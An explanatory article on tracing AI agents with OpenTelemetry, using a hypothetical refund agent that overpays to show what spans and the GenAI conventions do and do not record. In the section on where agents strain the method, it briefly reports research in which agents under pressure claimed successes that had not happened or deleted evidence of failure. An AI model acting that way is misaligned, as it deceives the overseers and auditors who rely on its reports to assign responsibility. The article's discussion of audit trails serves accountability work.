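# Tracing AI agents: observability standards, tool calls, decision points and accountability

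## What a trace is and what it is asked to prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action until a task ends. A trace records one such task as a set of linked entries, one per operation, so that an engineer can later reconstruct what ran, in what order and for how long. Engineers developed tracing in the 2000s to find the slow or broken parts of large web services. Makers of monitoring tools for agents have since adopted it, often along with its main open standard, OpenTelemetry. Researchers on audit and governance now also want outsiders to be able to use traces to establish who is responsible for what an agent did.

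### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program has to act for it. The program sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else stops the loop.

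Developers used to reformat tool descriptions for different models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on AgentOps* that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaced this work with a common format. The tools sit on separate servers, the model picks one from the descriptions in its prompt, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. A tool can also be another agent with its own loop. A task's execution chain is the whole sequence of model calls, tool calls and sub-agent calls that it sets off. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that nobody knows the chain's length, cost or route in advance, because the model decides each step only when it gets there.

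Suppose an online shop uses such an agent for customer support, and a customer asks for a 48-dollar refund. The agent calls the order lookup, which returns two orders, one for 48 dollars and one for 480. The agent picks the 480-dollar order by mistake. It passes that order to a second agent, the policy agent, which checks the refund against the shop's rules and approves it. The first agent then calls the payment tool, the shop pays out 480 dollars, and every call reports success.

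### Logs, metrics and traces

Observability is a term from control theory. It measures how well someone can understand the inside of a system from its outputs alone (Sigelman and McLean, 2019, *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far*). OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines the three main outputs that software emits. A log is a timestamped message, not necessarily tied to a particular request. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as an error rate. A trace follows a single request through every service it touches.

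Metrics are nearly useless for the refund, because one overpayment barely changes an average over thousands of refunds. The logs may well contain all the relevant information, but scattered among the messages of every other customer that minute. A trace keeps the information about one request together by recording it in spans.

A span is the record of one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* page lists what it contains:

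- **Identifiers.** Every span carries the identifier of its trace, which all spans in the trace share, and an identifier of its own.
- **Parent.** A span also carries the identifier of the span that it belongs under. The root span has no parent. With these identifiers software can rebuild the tree even when the spans come from different machines.
- **Times.** Each span has a start and an end. A child span usually falls inside its parent's interval, but the format doesn't insist on it: in OpenTelemetry's own teaching example one child ends four hours after its parent, almost certainly a typing slip, and the result is still a trace.
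- **Status.** The possible values are Unset, Error and Ok. Unset is the default, and OpenTelemetry defines it as completion without an error. Ok means that a developer explicitly marked the operation as successful.
- **Attributes.** These are named values, such as the model or the tool used. A value can be a string, a number, a true-or-false value or an array of these.
- **Events.** An event is a timestamped note about one moment within the span, such as a failed attempt before a retry.
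- **Links.** A link ties a span to a causally related span elsewhere, often in another trace. If the shop queued its refunds for a nightly payment run, that run would have its own trace, and a link could lead back to the customer's request.

OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API* tells developers to write new events as log records that carry the current span's identifiers, instead of as span events. Existing span events stay valid. Anyone who collects a recent trace may therefore need the matching logs too.

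The refund might leave a trace like this one:

| Span | Parent | What happened | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund task | none (root) | The support agent handled the request | Unset |
| Model call 1 | Refund task | The model asked for an order lookup | Unset |
| Order lookup | Refund task | The tool returned two orders | Unset |
| Model call 2 | Refund task | The model picked the 480-dollar order and asked for approval | Unset |
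| Policy agent | Refund task | The second agent ran its own loop | Unset |
| Policy model call | Policy agent | The second agent's model approved the refund | Unset |
| Model call 3 | Refund task | The model asked for the payment | Unset |
| Payment | Refund task | The tool paid 480 dollars | Unset |
| Model call 4 | Refund task | The model told the customer that the refund was on its way | Unset |

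The "What happened" column is explanation added to the trace. A bare trace holds each span's name, times, parent and a few attributes, and it includes the two orders only if the operator chose to record the contents of calls. The mistake has no span of its own because it happened somewhere inside model call 2, which took a second or two and ended normally. "Success" here mostly means that no code reported a failure, since a span's status is Unset until something sets it.

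### From Dapper to OpenTelemetry

Most of this vocabulary comes from Dapper, Google's internal tracing system. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the system after more than two years of use. One web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer who saw a slow search often could not guess which service was at fault. Dapper attached a trace identifier and a span identifier to each request and passed them along with every remote call. Google built this into a few common libraries, so most application programmers didn't have to do anything to trace their programs.

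Dapper's users were developers, about 200 of them on a typical weekday, and they mostly wanted to know why something was slow. Two design decisions followed from that. To protect privacy, Dapper recorded the names of remote calls but not their contents, unless a programmer chose to add them. It also kept only a sample of requests, because its designers expected any pattern worth noticing to turn up thousands of times in a busy service. Both decisions make sense for diagnosing slow searches but not for investigating the refund, where the contents (two orders, and an amount ten times too large) are what matter and the shop makes the payment only once. Even for diagnosing slowness, Sigelman and colleagues report, Dapper reliably showed which part of a system was slow but not always why, for instance when a request had merely queued behind others.

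Two open-source projects later made tracing available to everyone else. Packt's *Understanding the history of OpenTelemetry* dates the start of OpenTracing to 2016; the product manager of the other project, OpenCensus, worked at Google. The projects overlapped but were incompatible, so library developers had to pick one. In May 2019, Sigelman and McLean, one from each project, wrote that the biggest problem with either project was that there were two of them, and announced their merger into OpenTelemetry. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts such projects, archived the older project, OpenTracing, in January 2022 (CNCF, 2022). In March 2026, the OpenTelemetry specification stopped requiring new implementations to support OpenTracing, according to OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating OpenTracing compatibility requirements*.

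OpenTelemetry graduated on 21 May 2026, reaching the highest maturity level that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) grants. CNCF (2026) reported over 12,000 contributors from more than 2,800 companies, and 1.36 billion downloads of the JavaScript package in twelve months. The project had to pass an independent security audit and a governance review, but neither shows whether a particular company's traces would hold up as evidence.

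### Where agents strain the method

In an ordinary web service, programmers set the possible paths in advance, and a fault tends to appear as an error code, a delay or a missing step. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, describe two agent failures that show none of these signs. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet each tool call returns a success code. In the second, a reimbursement agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim with no error reported, but it has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. In both cases, as with the refund, the trace has the right structure and the fault lies in what one of the steps meant.

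This problem is not entirely new. OpenTelemetry's primer describes a web shop that is always up but doesn't always put the black shoes in the basket when the customer clicks on them. An engineer can trace that fault to code, which can be read, run again and corrected. The 480 dollars resulted from a model's choice, and the same request tomorrow might produce the right one. Steinder and Franke argue that replay, a standard way to study a failure, stops working for agents because identical inputs lead to different paths. It also becomes less useful to compare a bad trace with a good one, since two correct runs may look quite different. They add that a failure can appear long after its cause. For example, an agent may read an outdated entry from its memory at step 3 and fail because of it at step 18. Their position paper measures none of this, but the argument about replay follows directly from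 how models generate text.

Steinder and Franke also point out that operating systems assume a program reports its own status truthfully. They cite work in which agents under pressure reported successes that had not happened, or deleted evidence of failure. A reader therefore cannot take at face value the parts of a record that rely on an agent's own account of its work.

### Debugging and accountability

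In debugging, the operator wants to find the fault and fix it. For the refund, a trace that includes the contents of the calls is probably enough. An engineer sees that two orders went in and the wrong one came out, and adds a rule that the payment must match the amount the customer asked for. She doesn't need the trace to be complete or safe from tampering. If something is missing, she can check the order database, ask a colleague, or record more next time. OpenTelemetry's primer likewise defines an application as properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation.

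Accountability means that someone outside the operator can assign responsibility. An insurer or auditor who looks into the 480 dollars may have to choose between the company that runs the support agent, the supplier of the policy agent, and the manager who let software pay out such sums without a person's approval. The insurer or auditor can't rerun anything and has no particular reason to trust the shop, which produced the record and has a stake in the outcome. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. It distinguishes this from auditability, the system property that makes accountability possible, and from auditing, the work of reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence.

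An experiment by Wang and colleagues happens to show how far the two aims can diverge. They built 32 small tasks, among them a refund task with two order records, and ran each three times. In the faulty runs they deliberately altered one decision, for example so that the agent selected the wrong order. Every update to an order left a permanent audit entry. Without a chance to repair its work, the agent reached the correct final state in 25 per cent of runs. When it could make repairs after a failed check, that figure rose to 99 per cent. The share of runs without an unsafe operation stayed at 50 per cent, because the agent had still changed the wrong order before correcting it. An operator who looked only at final states would have considered the problem solved, although an auditor would still have found unsafe operations in half the runs. Because the researchers planted these faults, the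 figures don't measure how often real agents go wrong.

Several papers from 2026 describe what ordinary traces lack for auditing. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), agent monitoring platforms usually cover a single application stack, but organisations need to follow actions under delegated authority across many tools, even when access controls work correctly. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, observe that a reviewer must still work out which visible events mattered for a given conclusion. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, want a chronological, tamper-evident record that shows what changed, when, and who authorised it. They focus more on the whole life of a model, from training to deployment, than on single payments, but the same demand applies to payments.

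Taken together, these demands come down to five questions that an accountability record has to answer.

1. **What was done?** The shop paid 480 dollars against a particular order. An ordinary trace goes a long way here if it includes the arguments of the payment call.
2. **By which agent, and on whose authority?** The support agent requested the payment and the policy agent approved it. Somebody at the shop gave the first agent access to the payment tool, and the parent identifiers in a trace do not lead back to that person.
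3. **On what information, and for what stated reason?** It matters a good deal whether the lookup showed both amounts, and whether the policy agent ever saw the customer's message or only the order. The reason is a *stated* one because a model's explanation of its choice is more text from the model, which may or may not describe what produced the choice.
4. **Is the record complete?** If the trace shows no human approval, the auditor has to know whether nobody approved the payment or whether the approval went unrecorded.
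5. **Is it unaltered, and open to someone other than the operator?** *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, finds protection against later changes to be the least developed attribute in the work it reviews, and notes that in an audit the reader of a trace and its producer are often different parties. The shop's engineer can debug the refund without ever asking this question. For the insurer, the answers to the other four depend on it.

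## What the OpenTelemetry conventions specify for agents and tool calls

Programmers can attach any attributes they like to a span. If one team stores a tool's name under `tool` and another under `function_name`, a search for either attribute misses the other team's calls. A semantic convention prevents this by defining a shared set of span names, attributes and meanings. OpenTelemetry has written one for generative AI, in which most attributes begin with `gen_ai.`. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* reports that some agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) had built-in instrumentation, the code that creates spans, while others relied on integrations with monitoring tools. OpenTelemetry wanted to unify how all of them collect and report data.

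The conventions largely determine what an outsider can expect to find in a trace of the refund. For example, an outsider can count on finding the amount only if the conventions define an attribute for it and require programs to fill it in.

### Requirement levels

OpenTelemetry assigns each attribute one of four requirement levels. Instrumentation must always fill in a Required attribute. It must fill in a Conditionally Required attribute when a stated condition holds, for example when the application has given the agent a name. It should fill in a Recommended attribute by default if the value is easy to get. It should fill in an Opt-In attribute only if the user has switched it on.

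Spans also have a kind. CLIENT means the program called something outside its own process, usually over a network, and INTERNAL means the work happened inside the process. The table below draws on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. It leaves out minor settings and `error.type`, which is Conditionally Required on every operation that ends in an error.

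| Operation | Span name | Kind | Required | Conditionally Required | Recommended | Opt-In |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `create_agent` | `create_agent` + agent name | CLIENT | operation, provider | agent name, identifier, version and description; requested model | server address | system instructions |
| `invoke_agent`, remote | `invoke_agent` + agent name | CLIENT | operation, provider | as above, plus conversation identifier and data source | token counts, reason for stopping, server address | messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
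| `invoke_agent`, same process | `invoke_agent` + agent name | INTERNAL | operation, provider | as for a remote agent | as for a remote agent, without the server address | as for a remote agent |
| `invoke_workflow` | `invoke_workflow` + workflow name | INTERNAL | operation | workflow name | none | messages |
| `chat` | `chat` + requested model | CLIENT, or INTERNAL for a model in the same process | operation, provider | requested model, conversation identifier, random seed | model that answered, response identifier, token counts, reason for stopping | messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
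| `execute_tool` | `execute_tool` + tool name | INTERNAL | operation | none | tool name, description and type; tool call identifier | arguments, result |
| `retrieval` | `retrieval` + data source | CLIENT | operation | data source, provider, requested model | server address | query text, documents found |

The conventions require few attributes for a tool call. Under v1.40, a program could record the 480-dollar payment as a span with a start, an end and one attribute, `gen_ai.operation.name`, set to `execute_tool`, and still meet every requirement. The tool's name was only Recommended. Greptime (2026), a database company that has compared the versions, reports that v1.41 requires the tool's name in the span's name. The order number and the amount remain Opt-In because they are arguments of the call.

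### Agents and workflows

A `create_agent` span records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service. The agent may be created months before it handles a particular customer, so the span will normally be in a different trace from the refund. It can include the system instructions, the standing text that tells the model how to behave. To find the instructions the agent started with, an investigator would look for an earlier `create_agent` span with the same `gen_ai.agent.id`. This works only if the operator has kept that span.

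Each agent run gets an `invoke_agent` span. Since v1.41 the conventions have defined separate versions of this span for agents on a remote service, such as AWS Bedrock Agents, and agents inside the calling program, such as those built with LangChain or CrewAI. Both versions have the same attributes, except that the remote one adds the server's address and port. Span kind matters more for accountability than the attributes do, because the remote version is a CLIENT span, which records the call only from the caller's side. The trace includes the remote agent's internal work only if its operator also recorded that work and linked it to the caller's span.

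Two attributes of `invoke_agent` are useful to an auditor. The agent's version lets the auditor tell whether the shop changed the agent after the overpayment. The conversation identifier links the traces of one customer's exchange with the agent, since each new message may start a new trace. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, instrumentation should record this identifier when it is readily available, as it is when the framework manages the chat history. Developers who manage the history themselves can choose whether to add it.

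The split in v1.41 also removed a recommendation from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* to record on the agent's span which model had answered. The newer text keeps only the model requested. This is probably an improvement, because one agent run can involve several models and a single value would be misleading, but a reader has to check the `chat` spans to find out which model produced which output.

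An `invoke_workflow` span groups several agents that work through a process together. Instrumentation should emit this span only when it can reliably recognise such a group. CrewAI has a distinct concept for the group, the crew, so its instrumentation should report a workflow. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) treats the coordinator as an agent like any other, so its instrumentation should report `invoke_agent`. The same arrangement of agents can therefore produce differently shaped span trees in the two frameworks, and both trees follow the conventions.

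These spans have no attribute for the person the agent acts for or the permission it uses. The application itself supplies the agent's name and identifier, so they do not prove the agent's identity.

### Model calls

The `chat` operation covers a call to a model that returns either text or a request for a tool. `generate_content` and `text_completion` cover other styles of model interface. The `embeddings` operation covers converting text into lists of numbers for search.

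The conventions distinguish the model requested from the model that answered. A program might request `gpt-4` and get an answer from a dated version, `gpt-4-0613`. The requested name is Conditionally Required and the answering model's name is only Recommended, although the latter is better evidence of which model ran. The provider's name is Required but can be wrong. Many companies offer models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, and instrumentation that detects only the interface may record `openai` for a model hosted elsewhere. The conventions allow for this by specifying that the provider's name should be based on the instrumentation's best knowledge, and they suggest the model names and server address as further clues.

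Settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, are Recommended. If the request included a random seed, instrumentation must record it. An investigator could use both to repeat the request, but OpenTelemetry describes reusing the seed only as making the same result more likely. This helps somewhat with the replay problem that Steinder and Franke raise but is far from solving it.

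Token counts, which measure text in the units providers usually charge by, are also Recommended. They can give a faint hint of content, since the next model call would have had a shorter input if the order lookup had returned nothing. But a count can't show which of two orders the model picked.

### Tools, retrieval and memory

The `execute_tool` span records the tool's execution, not the model's request for it. The conventions distinguish three types of tool: a `function`, which the client application runs with arguments from the model; an `extension`, which calls an external service from the agent's side; and a `datastore`, which the agent queries for information.

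Whether a tool call has a span depends on who wrote the tool. OpenTelemetry asks GenAI instrumentation to record tool calls where it can, and separate instrumentation may cover tools on MCP servers. But many tools are ordinary functions in the application's own code. When automatic instrumentation misses these, OpenTelemetry encourages but does not require developers to instrument them by hand. The refund's payment tool could well be such a function, in which case the most important action in the chain has a span only if someone at the shop added it.

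A `retrieval` span records a search in a document collection or similar source. If the policy agent had looked up the shop's refund rules, the span would record the data source and, with the Opt-In attributes switched on, the query and the documents found. For each document, the conventions specify at least an identifier and a relevance score, but not the text. If the shop later rewrites its refund rules under the same identifier, the trace will no longer show which version the agent saw.

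The v1.41 operation list has no value for reading or writing an agent's memory. Instrumentation may use a custom value when no standard one applies, or it may record memory access as `execute_tool` if the agent reaches its notes through a tool, or as `retrieval` if it searches them. To trace a failure to an outdated memory entry across several systems, an engineer would first have to learn how each framework records a memory read.

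### The refund as a span tree

With these names, the refund from the first section looks like this. The identifiers, token counts and server address are invented, and the model names come from OpenTelemetry's examples. An asterisk marks an Opt-In attribute, and the message contents are shortened.

```
invoke_agent support_agent                                INTERNAL
│    gen_ai.operation.name           invoke_agent
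│    gen_ai.provider.name            openai
│    gen_ai.agent.name               support_agent
│    gen_ai.agent.version            2.3.0
│    gen_ai.conversation.id          conv_8841
│
├─ chat gpt-4                                             CLIENT
│    gen_ai.response.model           gpt-4-0613
│    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens       612
│    gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  ["tool_calls"]
│  * gen_ai.output.messages          call_A1: lookup_orders
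│
├─ execute_tool lookup_orders                             INTERNAL
│    gen_ai.tool.call.id             call_A1
│    gen_ai.tool.type                function
│  * gen_ai.tool.call.result         order 5521: 48; order 5530: 480
│
├─ chat gpt-4                                             CLIENT
│    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens       701
│    gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  ["tool_calls"]
│  * gen_ai.output.messages          call_B2: check_policy, order 5530
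│
├─ invoke_agent policy_agent                              CLIENT
│  │    gen_ai.agent.name            policy_agent
│  │    server.address               policy.example.com
│  │
│  └─ chat gpt-4                                          CLIENT
│       * gen_ai.output.messages     "Refund approved."
│
├─ chat gpt-4                                             CLIENT
│    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens       748
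│    gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  ["tool_calls"]
│  * gen_ai.output.messages          call_C3: issue_refund, order 5530, 480
│
├─ execute_tool issue_refund                              INTERNAL
│    gen_ai.tool.call.id             call_C3
│    gen_ai.tool.type                function
│  * gen_ai.tool.call.arguments      order 5530, amount 480
│  * gen_ai.tool.call.result         paid
│
└─ chat gpt-4                                             CLIENT
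     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens       790
     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  ["stop"]
```

Without the starred lines, the tree still shows that the support agent looked up orders, consulted the policy agent and ran a tool called `issue_refund`, but it no longer contains either order or any amount. The starred lines are absent by default because, under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should not capture message content unless the user asks for it.

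### How a tool call's identifier links request and execution

The model's request for the payment and the payment itself are recorded in separate spans. Both spans have the support agent's span as their parent, so the parent identifiers don't link the request to the payment, but the tool call's identifier does. Each tool call in a model's reply has its own identifier, here `call_C3`. The program copies it to `gen_ai.tool.call.id` on the tool's span and attaches it again when sending the result to the model, so that the model can match the result to its request. A complete record therefore has `call_C3` in the output messages of one `chat` span, in the `execute_tool` span, and in the input messages of the next `chat` span.

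Only the middle copy of the identifier, the one on the tool span, has its own attribute. The other two are inside the messages, which are Opt-In. With content capture off, the tool span's identifier matches nothing else in the trace, and a reader has to infer from the order of events which request led to which call. That works for the refund, where each request leads to one call, but not when a model requests several calls to the same tool at once, because the spans may overlap and finish in any order.

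The conventions also leave a gap when the model calls the policy agent. The model requested that agent's approval under the identifier `call_B2`, but neither version of `invoke_agent` lists an attribute for a tool call's identifier. Instrumentation can get around this by placing an `execute_tool` span between the two agents. *AI agent observability*, a guide by the monitoring software maker Sentry, shows this arrangement with a tool called `transfer_to_writer` that contains the run of a second agent. Here too, the same handover can produce two different valid trees, and only the one with the extra span has a standard place for the identifier.

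The attribute lists for `chat` and `execute_tool` spans do not include the agent's name or identifier. To find out which agent ran `issue_refund`, a reader follows the parent identifier up to the `invoke_agent` span. If that span is missing, the `issue_refund` span does not show which agent requested the refund.

Matching a tool call to its result by identifier is fragile. In OpenTelemetry's own example of a weather lookup, the identifier on the result begins with a stray space, so a program that compared it exactly with the identifier on the call would find no match.

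### From v1.36 to v1.41

The conventions changed quickly, and the version affects what a trace can contain. Greptime gives the sequence:

| Version | Main changes for GenAI |
| --- | --- |
| v1.37 | A new format for chat history took over from separate events for each message; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system` |
| v1.38 | Tool definitions and details of tool calls; an event for evaluation results; guidance on the span kind of `invoke_agent` |
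| v1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| v1.40 | The `retrieval` span; counts of cached tokens |
| v1.41 | The `invoke_workflow` span; separate definitions of `invoke_agent` for remote and in-process agents; counts of reasoning tokens; the tool's name required in the tool span's name |

Up to v1.36, instrumentation that captured content wrote an event for every message. Greptime explains that longer conversations therefore produced many small events that were hard to search and connect. In an agent loop, the customer's first message about the refund could appear again with every model call. Since v1.37, one structured attribute holds the whole history of a model call, with the messages in the order the model received them. This helps an investigator see in one place what the model had received when it picked the 480-dollar order.

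Many programs still emit the old format. To avoid breaking users' dashboards, OpenTelemetry told maintainers of existing instrumentation that uses v1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep that format as the default. Users can switch to the new one by adding `gen_ai_latest_experimental` to the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. The program then emits only the newest version that its instrumentation supports.

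Two correctly configured programs in the same company can write different attributes to the same trace. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss spans from a program that still writes `gen_ai.system`. Missing attributes are a bigger problem than renamed ones. Attributes for the details of tool calls were only added in v1.38, so a payment span in the v1.36 format has no standard attribute for the amount, even if the shop is willing to record it.

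The new setting also allows the version to change, because it selects the "latest" one. Upgrading the instrumentation library can therefore change what the setting means while the configuration stays the same. Anyone reading an old trace needs to know which library version produced it.

### Are the conventions stable?

The specification marks OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions as "Development", an early status under which names and meanings may still change. On the agent spans, only three general attributes are Stable: `error.type`, `server.address` and `server.port`. Every attribute that begins with `gen_ai.` is in Development. OpenTelemetry's graduation in May 2026 applied to the project as a whole and did not change the status of these conventions.

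In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to their own repository. According to *Moved*, a notice on the old page, the project no longer maintains them there. The new repository existed by 22 May, when a public index of software projects recorded 123 open issues in it. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June and explains that it lets the GenAI conventions develop and number their versions separately. Wang reports that on 21 August the new repository was still marked Development and had no official release. By then it had gained new material, including an operation for planning.

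In a trade article dated 22 June, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, Shah (2026) wrote that the responsible group had stabilised the conventions that month. The status marks and Wang's later check of the repository contradict this. The article also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although v1.37 had already replaced that attribute. Shah most likely mistook the move for a stable release.

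The newest names had no numbered release, which matters to anyone who keeps traces for years. OpenTelemetry data can carry a schema URL that identifies the version of the conventions in use, but the schema URL section of the new repository's README contained only "TODO". An engineer debugging last night's failure can manage without it because she knows what she installed, but an insurer who opens the refund trace three years later needs a record of what the names meant at the time.

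### Rival schemas

Other schemas for tracing language models are in use alongside OpenTelemetry's. OpenInference comes from Arize AI and OpenLLMetry from Traceloop, both makers of monitoring tools, and both schemas use OpenTelemetry's span format with attribute names of their own. The OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, has its own span types as well. The same call to the payment tool looks like this in each:

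| Schema | Marks the span as a tool call | Tool name | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry | `gen_ai.operation.name` = `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| OpenInference | `openinference.span.kind` = `TOOL` | `tool.name` | `input.value` | `output.value` |
| OpenLLMetry | `traceloop.span.kind` = `tool` | `traceloop.entity.name` | `traceloop.entity.input` | `traceloop.entity.output` |
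| OpenAI Agents SDK | `type` = `function` | `name` | `input` | `output` |

These four values translate easily, so any of the conversions will preserve the amount of 480 dollars if the original program recorded it. The tool call's identifier is more likely to be lost. A converter can copy it directly into `gen_ai.tool.call.id` only if the source put it on the tool's span. If the source kept it in the messages, the converter has to search for it there, and may not find it if the source flattened the messages into plain text.

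Whole spans can also lose their meaning. The Agents SDK has span types for a handoff, in which one agent passes control to another, and for a guardrail, a check that can stop a run. The v1.41 list of operations contains neither. A converter can invent a value or emit a general-purpose span, but either way, software that knows only the standard names will not recognise the handoff or guardrail. If a guardrail had checked and allowed the 480-dollar payment, an auditor would want to see that check under a recognisable name.

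Products that support the OpenTelemetry conventions still apply them differently. One Sentry guide uses `gen_ai.request` as the operation for every model call, although that value is not on the OpenTelemetry list. Another shows standard `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` spans under the Vercel eve framework's own `ai.eve.turn` span. That guide also advises developers to keep a single telemetry provider, because two would produce duplicate spans. Duplicates are a nuisance in debugging, but in an investigation two `issue_refund` spans could look like two payments. The quickest way to show that there was only one payment would be to check that both spans have the same tool call identifier.

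Monitoring companies deal with some of these differences after the data has left the program. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers how to convert different GenAI schemas to a common form in the collector, a program that receives telemetry and forwards it to storage. According to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*, Honeycomb's own product supports the conventions at v1.40.0, one version before workflow spans were added. Nobody has to change the agent when the collector does the conversion, but the stored record is then a converted copy. If an attribute is absent, an auditor can't tell whether the program never recorded it or the collector dropped it, unless the operator has kept the original or the conversion rules.

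### Checking conformity with Weaver

At least part of a vendor's claim to support the conventions is easy to test. OpenTelemetry keeps the definitions in structured files and generates much of the documentation from them. Its Weaver tool can read those files and check a program's telemetry against them.

Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes a conformance test for OpenInference. Arize AI runs its instrumentation against mock model services that always return the same replies, sends the resulting traces to Weaver's `registry live-check` command, and prints which standard attributes were present and which were missing. The test also covers a conversion that writes `gen_ai.` attributes alongside OpenInference's own. Because the replies are fixed, the results are repeatable and the tester knows in advance which calls a trace should contain, which nobody knows for a trace from a live system.

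Weaver compares a trace with definitions, so it can catch a misspelt attribute or a token count stored as text. It cannot check whether the trace matches what happened. The refund trace would pass with the correct amount of 480 dollars, but also if faulty instrumentation had written 48. If the payment tool has no span, Weaver cannot check that call at all.

Organisations can also use Weaver to add their own attributes to OpenTelemetry's and generate code from them, as skills.sh's *OpenTelemetry Weaver* explains. The shop could define one attribute for the employee who authorised a refund and another for the limit that applied. These would fill a gap in the standard, but the insurer would need the shop's definitions to interpret them, and other companies in the chain would have no reason to use the same names.

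Writing instrumentation for each new framework takes a lot of engineering time, and OpenTelemetry has tested whether agents can do much of it. Its post *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (12 November 2026) describes a team of agents that inspects a framework, proposes a plan, and writes the instrumentation according to the GenAI conventions. The agents use Weaver to check the telemetry, and engineers review both the plan and the finished code. The review of the plan matters most for accountability, because the plan determines where each span begins and ends. If a span ends when the agent queues a refund, before any money moves, its attributes could all be correct and it could still show a payment that never happened.

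## Recording prompts, tool arguments and results

Without the Opt-In attributes, the refund trace lacks the customer's request, the two orders and the amount paid. To include them, the shop has to turn on content capture, which records the text of prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results.

OpenTelemetry has an attribute for each missing item:

| Missing from the default trace | Attribute | Span |
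| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's request for 48 dollars | `gen_ai.input.messages` | the support agent's `chat` spans |
| The shop's standing instructions to the agent | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | `chat`, `invoke_agent` |
| The description of `issue_refund` that the model read | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | `chat`, `invoke_agent` |
| The two orders | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `execute_tool lookup_orders` |
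| The order number and the 480 dollars | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `execute_tool issue_refund` |
| The policy agent's approval | `gen_ai.output.messages` | the policy agent's `chat` span |

Even with everything switched on, an item may not appear where the table lists it. If the shop sends its standing instructions as part of the chat history, they belong in `gen_ai.input.messages`, and `gen_ai.system_instructions` stays empty. The result attribute is only for tools that ran successfully. If the payment service had refused the refund and explained why, the explanation would probably appear only in the input of the next model call.

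### The format of a tool call

Each recorded message has a role and a list of parts. The order lookup takes up two parts, the first in an `assistant` message and the second in a `tool` message. The email address is invented.

```json
{
  "type": "tool_call",
  "id": "call_A1",
  "name": "lookup_orders",
  "arguments": { "email": "ana@example.com" }
}
```

```json
{
  "type": "tool_call_response",
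  "id": "call_A1",
  "result": [
    { "order": 5521, "amount": 48 },
    { "order": 5530, "amount": 480 }
  ]
}
```

The program normally resends the whole history with every model call, so full capture puts the email address in at least five places: the output of the first model call, the arguments on the tool's span, and the inputs of the three later model calls. Some of this duplication is useful, because the model's output contains the payment amount it generated and the tool's span contains the arguments the program actually used. If a bug in the shop's code had changed 48 to 480 between the two, only a trace with both would reveal it.

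Most of the duplication only takes up space. The input to the last of the support agent's four model calls was 790 tokens long and repeated nearly everything in the earlier inputs, but storing all four takes 2,851 tokens. Longer tasks duplicate much more. If every step adds 500 tokens, the hundredth input has 50,000 tokens and the hundred inputs together have about 2.5 million.

A single request can be large too. Anthropic raised the maximum request size from 32 to 128 megabytes on 28 October 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Five days later it introduced message threads, in beta, which keep a conversation on the server so that each new request contains only the new messages. The server deletes a thread within an hour of its last use. With threads, software that records outgoing requests would store each message once, but an investigator would have to piece the history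 together from several requests.

### Where to keep the content

With OpenTelemetry, developers can record no content, record it in the telemetry on either the span or an event, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span.

| Place | Size and cost | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere (the default) | No extra cost | Nobody |
| On the span | Large, and possibly over the monitoring service's limit for a single value | Anyone who can open the trace |
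| On an event | About as large, but always in structured form, whereas some languages can only put the JSON on a span as one long string | Anyone who can open the events |
| In separate storage | The span stays small, but the shop has to run and pay for a second store | Only people with access to that store |

OpenTelemetry considers recording content on the span best when the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them, for example while a product is in testing. For production systems with a lot of content or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately.

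Instrumentation can let the shop upload the content through a hook, a function that the shop writes and that runs inside the agent's program. The hook receives the instructions, inputs and outputs of a model call, along with the span. Instrumentation should call the hook even for traces that sampling will discard, so the shop could keep the text of every refund conversation but only one trace in a hundred. The hook can also change the messages before they reach the span, so the text in the span may differ from what the model received.

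The hook covers model calls but not the tools' own spans. The shop would store the model's request to pay 480 dollars, but not the arguments the payment tool actually ran with, unless it recorded those separately.

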